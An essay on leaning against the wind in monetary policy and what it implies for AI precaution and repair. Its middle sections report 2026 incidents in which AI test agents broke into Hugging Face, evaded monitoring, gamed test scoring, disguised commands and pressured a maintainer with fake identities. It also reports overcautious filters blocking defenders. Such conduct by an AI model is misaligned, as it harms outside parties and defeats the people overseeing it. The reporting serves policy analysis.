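Leaning makes a crisis slightly less likely but still increases the expected loss. If unemployment in a crisis were 5 points above normal no matter what the central bank had done, the last figure would be 1.57, and leaning would come out slightly ahead in that quarter. This assumption explains much of the disagreement among economists who do these calculations. Svensson (2017), in *Leaning Against the Wind*, finds that studies which ignore the second cost tend to recommend some leaning, but too little to matter.

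Svensson concluded that weak macroprudential rules strengthen the case against leaning, although its supporters often defend it as a last resort for countries with such rules. Suppose that weak rules let debt grow faster, so that the chance of a crisis starting rises from 3.2 to 4.2 percent a year. The chance of being in a crisis then rises from 6.4 to 8.4 percent, so a crisis is more likely to hit an economy that leaning has already weakened. Leaning also prevents more crises, because slowing debt growth reduces the chance of a crisis more when debt is growing fast. The harm and the benefit both increase by about 30 percent, and because the harm was larger to begin with, the gap between them widens.

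Overturning Svensson's result would require the effect of interest rates on crises to be 5 to 40 standard errors larger than he assumed. Sampling error is therefore very unlikely to explain the result, but the model itself could still be wrong. Svensson assumed that interest rates affect crises only through the growth of debt, and that unemployment returns to normal two years after a crisis begins. Other economists have challenged both assumptions.

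### Rate rises during a boom

It is hard to learn from history whether rate rises prevent crises, because central banks tend to raise rates when the economy is overheating, which is also when crises become more likely. Researchers need rate rises that were unrelated to the country's own economy. Schularick, ter Steege and Ward (2020), in *Leaning Against the Wind and Crisis Risk*, found them in countries that had pegged their currencies to another country's.

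If a country pegs its currency to another's and money can move freely between them, it has to match the other country's interest rate. Otherwise investors move their money to whichever country pays more, and the peg breaks. In December 1991, for example, Germany's central bank raised its rate to fight inflation after reunification. Sweden had to follow to protect its exchange rate, whatever its own economy needed.

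Schularick and colleagues used data on 17 countries since 1870. They counted only the part of each foreign rate change that nobody could have predicted from the foreign country's economic statistics, so households and firms could not have prepared for it. In their data, the foreign central bank raised its rate during 98 of the 171 credit booms in countries with pegs.

They report that raising the policy rate by an extra percentage point during a boom increased the risk of a crisis within a year by about 10 percentage points. The estimate depends on the method. The increase was 4 points in credit booms generally, nearly double the usual annual risk of 4.8 percent, and 6 to 8 points if house or share prices were booming too. When rate rises were estimated separately from cuts, a rise added 8 to 14 points. The risk stayed high for about two years. Over the five years after the rise, it reliably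 fell below normal only in the fourth year, and only after booms in both credit and shares.

In booms that combined credit and shares, raising rates early did less harm than raising them late, but it did not reduce the risk of a crisis, even though less bad debt should have built up by then. In the other booms, the researchers could not show any difference between early and late rises. Leaning didn't make the crises that followed milder either. Output fell about 8 percent below its trend whether or not rates had gone up beforehand.

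This result is much worse for leaning than Svensson's. He found that raising rates reduces the danger a little but does a lot of harm. Here raising rates adds to the danger, so a more certain warning is no reason to do it. The results may differ because Svensson looked only at the growth of debt, while a rate rise also makes existing loans harder to repay and lowers the value of the houses and shares that secure them.

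However, the study covers only surprise changes in interest rates, as Schularick and colleagues stress. It can't show what would happen if a central bank announced in advance that it would always raise rates in a credit boom, as William White had proposed. They reply that such a policy would look like a series of surprises until people came to believe in it. That is a good argument about the policy's first few years, but not about later ones. A central bank defending a peg is also less free than others to reverse a rate rise when borrowers get into trouble, so the same rise may do less damage in countries without a peg.

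### Sweden after 2010

Sweden's Riksbank is the best-known recent case of a central bank accused of leaning too early. It raised its policy rate from 0.25 percent in mid-2010 to 2 percent in July 2011, and mentioned the risks from household debt when explaining its decisions. Svensson, who voted for lower rates while on its board, published his estimate of the damage after he left.

In *Why Leaning Against the Wind Is the Wrong Monetary Policy for Sweden*, Svensson (2014) calculated that if the Riksbank had kept its policy rate at 0.25 percent, unemployment might have been about 1.2 percentage points lower and inflation would have remained close to the 2 percent target. Using the Riksbank's own estimates, he also found that the benefit of a one-percentage-point rate rise, from rarer and milder crises, was about 0.4 percent of its cost.

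Svensson thought the policy had even increased the burden of debt, which would mean the Riksbank harmed the people it wanted to protect. A higher rate reduced inflation much sooner than it reduced household debt, because Swedish households renewed their mortgages about every seven years and repaid little in between. By May 2014, a loan taken out in November 2011 was worth 5 percent more in real terms than it would have been with inflation on target.

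The Riksbank disputed almost all of this. In a 2014 speech, *Swedish monetary policy after the financial crisis*, deputy governor Per Jansson said that the bank had raised rates mainly because the economy was recovering fast, and that debt had played a minor part. Sweden's National Institute of Economic Research had expected the rate to go even higher, to just over 4 percent by the end of 2014. Svensson himself had supported a path in July 2011 that reached 3.8 percent by the middle of 2014. Jansson therefore thought it unreasonable to treat 0.25 percent as the policy of a central bank that does not lean. He also thought five years of such low rates would have been dangerous, because household lending was growing by almost 10 percent a year in mid-2010 and Sweden had no proper framework for macroprudential policy until August 2013.

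The Swedish parliament asked the American economist Marvin Goodfriend and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, to review the dispute. In *Review of the Riksbank's Monetary Policy 2010-2015* (2015), they judged that the rate rises of 2010 and 2011 were "not unreasonable" given what the bank knew at the time. But they found that by 2012 the majority on the board was holding the rate above what the inflation target justified because it worried about house prices and debt, and that in 2013 it was slow to cut. By the time of the review, the policy rate was below zero. In *The Executive Board's consultation response* (2016), the Riksbank accepted that it had at times cut rates slightly more slowly because of household debt, but said it had stopped doing so when low inflation began to threaten public confidence in the target.

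Svensson welcomed the criticism of the later years but rejected the reviewers' defence of the earlier ones. He and fellow board member Karolina Ekholm had voted for a lower rate at each meeting.

The 1.2-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much leaning hurt Sweden. It measures the effect of all the rate rises, some of which the Riksbank would have made even if it had ignored household debt. It also relies on hindsight, since nearly every forecaster expected a stronger recovery. But the bank did lean in 2012 and 2013, though only slightly by its own account, and it stopped when leaning interfered with its main job. No crisis occurred, so nobody can tell whether leaning prevented one.

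### The case for leaning through the whole cycle

Some economists reach a more favourable result by studying a central bank that leans as a permanent rule. *The Tradeoffs in Leaning Against the Wind* (Gourio, Kashyap and Sim, 2017) uses a model economy in which excess lending makes a crisis more likely to compare a central bank that responds to lending with one that responds to output. With the leaning rule, the average chance of a crisis fell only from 2.06 to 1.98 percent a year, and inflation and output became less stable. People in the model were still better off, by the equivalent of consuming 0.18 percent more every year.

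Such a small reduction is worth having because a crisis in this model permanently lowers output by 10 percent, whereas Svensson assumes a crisis ends within two years. Gourio and colleagues chose the 10 percent figure after noting that US output in 2016 was still about 13 percent below its pre-crisis trend. The benefit of leaning shrinks when crises do less damage, and disappears when lending has little effect on crises or people in the model don't mind risk much. Svensson has warned that results from a similar kind of model may not be robust, and that they depend heavily on assuming a realistic effect of interest rates on unemployment.

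*Loose Monetary Policy and Financial Instability* (Grimm, Jordà and colleagues, 2026) used historical evidence to study what happens when a central bank keeps its interest rate too low for years. It compared the inflation-adjusted policy rate with the "natural" rate, the level at which the economy has full employment and stable inflation. When the policy rate averaged one percentage point lower relative to the natural rate over five years, the chance of a financial crisis was 2.2 percentage points higher five to seven years later, and 3.2 points higher seven to nine years later. The usual chance in any three-year period was 10.5 percent.

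Before 2008, the European Central Bank's policy rate was about right for Germany and its neighbours but much too low for Spain and Ireland, where lending boomed. Grimm and colleagues used currency pegs to test whether low rates were causing financial crises, and concluded that they probably were. Nobody can observe the natural rate directly, so a central bank applying this finding would have to estimate it and could easily be wrong.

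Combining these numbers with Svensson's gives a rough comparison. Keeping rates one point higher for five years would add about 35 point-quarters of unemployment. If the link that Grimm and colleagues found works in reverse, the higher rates would reduce the chance of a crisis by at most 5.4 percentage points. A crisis that raises unemployment by 5 points for two years adds 40 point-quarters, so leaning would prevent only about 2 on average. But if the damage lasted 32 years, leaning would prevent as much unemployment as it caused. Economists who think crises do permanent damage can therefore accept most of Svensson's estimates and still disagree with him, although this calculation makes leaning look better than it is because it leaves out his second cost.

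Moritz Schularick co-wrote both historical studies, one finding that raising rates causes crises and the other that low rates do. Jiménez, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2026), in *Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Crises*, show how both can be true. In 150 years of data from 17 countries, rate rises made a banking crisis more likely only if they followed a long period of cuts. The cuts encouraged risky lending, and the rises then exposed the bad loans. When rates had fallen for five years and then risen for three, and the country had entered the red zone of fast-growing debt and asset prices, a crisis followed within three years 36 percent of the time. With only one of those conditions, the figure was about 10 percent, close to the average.

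The time to lean with the policy rate seems to be before a dangerous boom exists, by not keeping rates too low for too long. Once the warning signs are clear, a rate rise may set off the crisis, so it is risky to wait for a good signal and then act on it with a blunt tool. In a model by Andrew Filardo and Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the BIS, the best policy similarly leans throughout the cycle, more strongly as the boom grows, but eases off when a crisis is close.

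### What a false alarm costs in AI

Nobody has done a calculation like Svensson's for AI. It would need estimates of what people lose when a government or company delays or restricts a model, and of how much danger this removes. There is some evidence on the losses, mostly from neighbouring fields.

The most obvious loss is the model's benefit to people who would have used it. Italy provides a small natural experiment. At the end of March 2023, its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used public work on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. In a first analysis of more than 8,000 people, they found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. In a later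 analysis of more than 36,000, they found that less experienced programmers did more and better work for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones did less routine work.

The two analyses reach different conclusions about whether the ban did harm on average, so they can't support a large estimate in either direction. They also concern the models of early 2023. People rely on AI for much more of their work in late 2026, so a sudden ban would probably do more harm now. Delaying a new model does less harm than withdrawing an old one, because users still have the old one and lose only the difference between the two for as long as the delay lasts. But that difference might be large if the new model could, for instance, speed up the search for a drug.

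Precautions can also favour large firms, which can more easily afford lawyers and safety testers. For example, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent soon after the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, though most of this change faded by the end of the year. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones.

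These are large effects, but the GDPR applies to almost everyone who handles personal data. A rule for frontier AI can exempt small firms, as California's 2025 law largely does by placing its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Small firms might still suffer if the government delays a large developer's model that they build their products on.

Restrictions may push work to other countries. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern found that American research in the field then fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, with most of the shortfall in the first two years. Elite universities and scientists with foreign partners led the recovery, so the policy seems to have hurt less well-connected researchers most. AI developers would find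 it harder to move than biologists did, because training a frontier model takes huge data centres, but their customers could switch to a foreign model much more easily.

Finally, acting too early can damage credibility, since people who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next warning. The best measurements come from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that when an area's share of false alarms is one standard deviation higher, tornadoes there kill 12 to 29 percent more people. But a 2019 survey of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States found no link between the actual false-alarm rate where they lived and whether they took shelter. Most respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they are.

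If the first result is right, each false alarm about AI makes later warnings less effective, a harm that the threshold rule does not count. However, tornado warnings are frequent, and people can see whether a tornado came. With AI, it is often impossible to tell whether an alarm was false, so people may judge the warning by what they already think of whoever gave it.

### Two delayed models

The best-known alleged false alarm in AI concerned GPT-2, a program that could continue text in passable English. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), because of "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news, impersonation and spam. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity.

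OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It used the time to work with outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University, for example, found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August version. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

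By then, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had copied it. In August 2019 they published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. This weakened OpenAI's precaution, but it also provided some evidence about the danger. A comparable model had been public for more than two months without any obvious harm, so OpenAI's restraint probably didn't prevent a wave of abuse.

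In that sense GPT-2 was probably a false alarm that did little harm. Researchers outside OpenAI waited nine months for a model that few people needed for their work. The company could reverse the decision at any time, and did so in steps as it learned more. The damage to its credibility is harder to judge. People still bring up GPT-2 when an AI company calls its own product dangerous, but nobody has measured whether they take such warnings less seriously because of it.

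In 2019 OpenAI had been guessing what strangers might do with its model, but in September 2026 it held back another model because of how the model itself behaved. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

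A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so customers waited a few weeks longer than planned for a better model and could use OpenAI's existing ones in the meantime. OpenAI lost some sales to competitors and whatever it had spent preparing the release. These losses are small compared with the harm from a failure in a model that so many people would have used. The quick replacement doesn't show that the alarm was false, because GPT-6.2 Astra is a different model and nobody outside the company can test the one it shelved.

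Neither case is much evidence of what would be lost by stopping a whole industry, or by stopping one company for years. Each delay was short, affected one model and ended when the company chose. If OpenAI had held GPT-6.1 Astra back for a year with no successor, its competitors would have taken many of its customers. A company that expects such losses has a strong incentive to conclude that a worrying test result is less serious than it first seemed.

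### Whether AI restrictions can backfire

Raising interest rates can cause the financial crisis it was meant to prevent, because higher rates directly hurt the borrowers whose defaults would start the crisis. Most AI precautions don't directly increase the risk they are meant to reduce. For example, a model doesn't become more dangerous because its developer keeps it in the laboratory for another month. If AI restrictions backfire, it will usually be because of how other people respond to them.

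When a model is banned, its users may turn to something less safe. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky found a significant increase in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks. Most people using these tools presumably wanted ChatGPT itself, so the ban didn't make them much less safe. A ban on the most carefully tested models could do more harm if people replaced them with models that have no safeguards, but no one has a good measurement of how many would.

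Competitors may also respond, as the students at Brown did by copying GPT-2. A larger case is the American restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. Critics argue that it led Chinese companies to design their own chips and find ways to train good models with less computing power, making later controls less effective. Supporters point out that the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, described the chip ban as his company's main problem. Both could be right, but nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the restriction, so we can't tell whether it backfired.

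A general pause in training might make later progress more sudden. Chips would keep improving and researchers would keep having ideas, so when the pause ended, developers could put several years of improvements into one model. Safety testers would then lose the warning that gradual progress gives them. This argument is plausible but untested, since no government has imposed such a pause, and it leaves out whatever safety researchers might achieve in the meantime. It is also weaker against a rule covering one dangerous ability, such as help with building weapons, than against a halt to all large training runs.

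Restrictions could even lead to fewer warnings. If a bad test result can stop a release, a company has a reason to run fewer tests, or easier ones. A government can counter this by requiring the tests and letting outsiders run them, but then it has to know which tests to require.

This evidence consists of a few episodes and some reasonable guesses. The lack of stronger evidence is a weak reason for confidence, because when most alarms are false, even a small chance of backfiring can cancel the benefit of a precaution. That chance is probably very low for a delay of a few weeks to a single model, but it could be substantial for a long halt that only some countries observe, because developers elsewhere would have the time and motive to catch up.

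## What waiting and repairing afterwards costs

The alternative to acting early is to let the disaster happen and then repair the damage. This is less attractive the more damage remains after the repair, which is L in the threshold rule. Before 2008 most central bankers thought L was small, and the mild recession after the technology crash seemed to prove them right. But banking crises usually leave much more damage, and some AI harms cannot be repaired.

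### What banking crises leave behind

An economy usually recovers quickly from a deep recession, but it tends to recover slowly from a financial crisis because households, companies and banks spend years paying off debt. In *How Should Central Banks Respond to Asset-Price Bubbles?*, Mishkin summarises a 2010 study by Carmen Reinhart and Vincent Reinhart of 15 severe national crises since the Second World War, along with the Great Depression, the 1973 oil shock and the crisis of 2007–2009. In the decade after such an episode, growth was typically about one percentage point a year lower, and unemployment in advanced economies was typically five points higher.

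An economy that grows by 2 percent a year instead of 3 is 9 percent smaller after ten years than it would have been. Schularick and colleagues' data since 1870 show a similar loss, with output falling about 8 percent below its trend after a crisis. Both figures may overstate the damage, because the years before a crisis often include a boom that could not have lasted.

Governments also come out of a crisis with more debt, because they rescue banks and spend more while their tax revenue falls. Mishkin notes that the United States and other rich countries ran deficits of more than 10 percent of GDP. A government with large debts can afford less repair after the next crisis. Ireland took on so many of its banks' losses that it needed a rescue itself in 2010.

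These losses make Svensson's assumption that a crisis ends within two years look optimistic, but they don't overturn his conclusion. In the rough comparison with Grimm and colleagues' figures, five years of higher rates added about 35 point-quarters of unemployment and prevented about 2. If a crisis adds 5 points to unemployment for ten years instead of two, the higher rates would prevent about 11 point-quarters, still less than a third of what they add. The losses are nonetheless a good reason to look for a more effective way to prevent crises.

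### Why the technology crash was cheap

After technology shares fell in 2000, the Federal Reserve cut its policy rate from 6.5 percent to 1 percent over two and a half years. The recession lasted eight months and unemployment peaked at 6.3 percent. Because banks had lent little against the shares, shareholders bore most of the losses.

VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* applies the same reasoning to today's AI shares. It argues that a bubble in a new technology can bring real benefits if investors finance it with shares instead of debt. Policymakers then have little reason to worry even if investors lose heavily, unless AI investment comes to rely on bank credit or the boom encourages risk-taking elsewhere.

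So repair can be cheap when the first people to suffer a loss don't pass it on. But the technology crash may have cost more than it seemed to. If White is right that the rate cuts after 2000 contributed to the housing boom, part of the crash's cost came in 2008.

### The Greenspan put

Traders called the Fed's habit of cutting rates after a crash the "Greenspan put", after the put option, which limits its owner's losses by giving them the right to sell something at a fixed price. As White points out, the Fed never raised rates to restrain the booms in between, so investors could expect it to help them in bad times without holding them back in good ones.

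Suppose a bank can make a loan that is equally likely to earn 10 or lose 12. The loan loses 1 on average, so a careful bank refuses it. If the bank expects a rescue to cover half of any loss, it risks only 6, and the loan earns it 2 on average. Economists call this tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss moral hazard.

According to Mishkin, waiting also gives each bank a reason to take the same risks as its rivals, which makes them all more likely to fail together. The central bank steps in only when many firms are in trouble at once, so a bank that fails alone gets no help.

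It is hard to tell how strong these effects are. Mishkin cites studies of Spain and Bolivia in which lower interest rates led banks to lend to riskier borrowers. These studies are good evidence that low rates encourage risk-taking, but they don't separate the effect of low rates from the effect of expecting a rescue.

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so an AI developer is partly protected from the consequences of a disaster even though nobody has promised to rescue it. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of harm, other people would bear at least nine tenths of it. This limit works like a put option that covers more of the loss as the disaster gets bigger. A developer may also expect less blame for a failure if its precautions were no worse than its competitors', which gives it a reason to take the same risks they do. Better public defences against AI could also make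 developers less careful, although nobody has measured whether they would.

Developers lose customers, staff time and reputation when something goes wrong. These losses give them a strong reason to avoid accidents they could survive, but much less reason to spend extra on preventing a disaster that would cost several times what the company could pay.

### Which AI harms can be repaired

An AI failure is easiest to repair when the faulty model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw the model, retrain it and compensate the people it harmed. Central banks have no remedy as good, because they cannot withdraw a bad loan after the borrower has spent the money.

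Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model. Anyone with a copy can keep running it and can train away its safeguards. Theft has the same effect, and the developer may not know who has the weights or even that they were stolen. However, the harm from such a release is not always beyond repair. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 after publishing the full model in November 2019, but it never needed to. If a published model turns out to be good at finding flaws in software, companies can still fix the flaws, provided they find them before attackers do.

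A fast response to a pandemic can prevent many deaths, but it can't undo the deaths that happen before it takes effect. The medical response to Covid-19 was one of the fastest in history. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use. Even so, the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had killed about 15 million people by the end of 2021. An engineered disease that spread faster or killed a larger share of the people it infected would leave less time to respond.

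A lasting loss of control over AI systems would be worse in a different way, because people could no longer repair the damage. In 2008, the central banks, courts and governments that had to deal with the crisis still worked. If AI systems could resist being shut down and interfere with the institutions that tried, people might understand exactly what had gone wrong and be unable to fix it.

### No lender of last resort

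Central banks have an unusually powerful tool for repairing one kind of disaster, a bank run, because they can create as much cash as frightened depositors ask for. In 1873, the British journalist Walter Bagehot set out the classic rule that in a panic, a central bank should lend freely, at a high interest rate, to anyone with good security. Economists call a central bank in this role the lender of last resort.

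Sometimes the promise to intervene is enough. In 2012 the European Central Bank announced that it would buy the bonds of troubled euro-area governments if necessary. Investors stopped selling, and the bank never had to buy any bonds under the programme.

An AI disaster would rarely come from a shortage of something a public body can create at will. A government would need vaccines, repaired software, spare equipment or trained staff, all of which somebody has to make or train. A promise wouldn't stop the damage either. A central bank can calm depositors by promising to lend, but a virus spreads the same way whether or not people trust the government. Insurance and public compensation could pay for losses afterwards, but they couldn't stop a disaster in progress.

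Even central banks have limited power to repair the damage after a crisis. Emergency lending helps banks that have sound loans but are short of cash, and in 2008 many banks had bad loans. The lending stopped the panic, but a long slump still followed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Several incidents in 2026 show how repair works with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. In the most serious one, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, so it had switched off some of their safeguards. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and each other. Some of the test problems had no known solution, and the agents looked for ways to cheat.

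Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

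OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe several warnings that appeared before the company understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the incident did not know how much this mattered |
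| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the network | On-call staff traced the activity to a test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded and taken over an internal server | OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in the next day |

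The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, nine days before OpenAI linked them to the intrusion. Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, within days, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a customer, contacted the company to ask whether its own data was safe.

The attack on Hugging Face had ended, at least partly by luck, by the time OpenAI stopped its tests. Wijk and colleagues report that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and they do not know why so many ended at once.

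The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private collections of code. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face found that the only customer content they reached was solutions to test problems in five datasets. The agents also took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also got into four accounts on four other services.

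The two companies could undo most of this. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and rebuilt its cluster. But nobody can be sure of taking back a file once it has been copied, and some agents had put private test data in a public dataset.

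OpenAI's first attempt at repair, on 5 and 6 July, failed. Rebuilding the server happened to wipe the message board, but within about a day of the restart the agents found another flaw and set up a new board. OpenAI had repaired the software, but the behaviour came from the model. The company later found that this kind of cheating had become more common during training, where it sometimes earned rewards. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of the server.

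Even a model under its developer's control took time to shut down. OpenAI reported that all work with the model family had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July.

It was also hard to establish what had happened. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which they needed to read more than a thousand very long records. They say the models were often unreliable at this. In about 7 percent of the records they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their own commands, though only on a small scale. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's repairs, but OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

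OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It already monitored much of its other work this way, and calculated that the current version of the monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue even though they knew the agents had triggered the alert.

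OpenAI also paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring the tests from the start was a narrow precaution that would almost certainly have cost less than the repair, though it is easier to pick the right precaution after the accident.

### Incidents at AISI and Anthropic

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem later in July. It had deliberately given the AI agents it was testing internet access and switched off filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities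 to pressure its maintainer.

This activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted. Before this cleanup, some agents had found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had created.

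AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It had not specifically told the agents to limit their internet use or avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. Anthropic was most concerned by a case in which Claude Mythos 5 tried very hard to place harmful code on PyPI, a public site where programmers get most of their Python software. Anthropic's review found that Claude had tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. The company considers these cases more serious than the similar behaviour it had described in earlier system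 cards.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes two responses. The company ran automated monitors over the records of recent internal tests and found no model that had broken through its test environment's containment to reach outside systems, although models had exploited mistakes in how the environments were set up. It also built a program that watches for models trying to break out of a test, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. The program limits what a model can do in a test but doesn't make the model less reckless.

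Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's cases had different causes but one thing in common: "they weren’t being monitored". Two of them came to light in ways that fit his view. OpenAI investigated in early July because a server had stopped working, and AISI investigated because an agent had used an anonymity network.

These incidents probably make repair look easier than it is, because we only know about the agents whose damage somebody discovered.

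### The case for resilience

The best-known case for relying on repair is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology even when it improves quickly. That would leave time to notice harm and respond to it. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

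They object that prevention is fragile. A policy of keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands has to work for every developer in every country, which gets harder as training becomes cheaper. The policy also concentrates AI in a few companies, so one company's failure does more damage and fewer outsiders can work on defences. A model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email might be advertising or fraud, and the email service that delivers it is better placed to detect which.

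The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of this argument. When the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters meant to prevent misuse slowed the repair by blocking much of the work, because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Forlini, the models that refused were Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that nobody could withdraw because its weights were published, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. AISI likewise credits ordinary good practice, such as having a person review new code, with stopping its agents' worst attempts.

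In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues reach a similar position without giving up on prevention. They expect controls on developers to weaken as more people become able to build a given model, so they argue that society also needs ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. Restrictions on new models can give society time to develop these. That time may be short, because in August 2026 OpenAI expected other developers' models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' abilities soon.

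The ability to repair damage afterwards can change whether a government should act. In the earlier example with a strong tool, the chance of disaster was 14 percent and the threshold for acting was 10 percent, so acting was the better choice. If the government could repair half the damage afterwards, the threshold would rise to 20 percent, and the government should wait.

### Speed and irreversibility

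Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on slow adoption, but the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A model can do harm from inside the laboratory, before the delays they describe have begun. They could answer that the harm was small and that both companies have since improved their defences, which is how resilience should work.

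The attack also developed faster than people responded. More than 50 agents joined the message board within hours of its first message, and about 700 were taking part in the attack less than three days later. If a danger doubles every day, a nine-day delay in responding lets it grow to more than 500 times its size. AI can speed up defence too, as Hugging Face showed, but Hugging Face had its own AI experts and computers, which a hospital or a water company might not have.

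Narayanan and Kapoor limited their claim in a November 2025 article they wrote with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. They agreed that AI able to match people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The case for relying on repair is therefore weakest for the most capable future systems, whose failures would also be the hardest to repair.

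Irreversible harm matters even if it is rare. Suppose nine disasters in ten cause a loss of 20, as before, and the tenth causes a loss of 1,000 that cannot be repaired. The average loss is 118. If the government learns to repair half the damage from the ordinary disasters, the average falls only to 109, and the threshold for using the strong tool rises from 1.7 to 1.8 percent. Better repair would halve the loss in most disasters but barely change how sure the government must be before it acts. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object that far fewer than one disaster in ten is irreparable. If the figure were one in 10,000, the same repairs would raise the threshold from about 10 to about 20 percent, and they would be right to put repair first.

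## Targeted tools in banking and their record

After 2008, bank regulators in most rich countries adopted tools narrower than the policy rate. These tools were in use during a pandemic, several housing booms and the collapse of a global bank. Their record is the best available evidence on whether targeted tools lean with less harm to the economy than blunt ones.

### Tinbergen's rule

The theoretical case for new tools comes from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. He showed that a government needs at least as many independent tools as it has goals, because with fewer it can reach all its goals only by luck.

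Suppose a central bank wants to cut lending by 4 percent without reducing spending. In this imaginary economy, an extra point on the policy rate cuts lending by 1 percent and spending by 1 percent. An extra point of required bank capital cuts lending by 2.5 percent and spending by 0.5 percent. If the central bank has only the policy rate, it must raise it by 4 points, and spending falls by 4 percent. If it can also change capital requirements, it needs a rate change r and a capital change k that satisfy two equations:

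lending: r + 2.5k = 4

spending: r + 0.5k = 0

The solution is k = 2 and r = −1. The central bank raises capital requirements by two points and cuts the policy rate by one, so lending falls by 4 percent and spending stays the same. This works only because the tools affect lending and spending in different proportions. If an extra point of capital also cut both equally, the second tool would not help.

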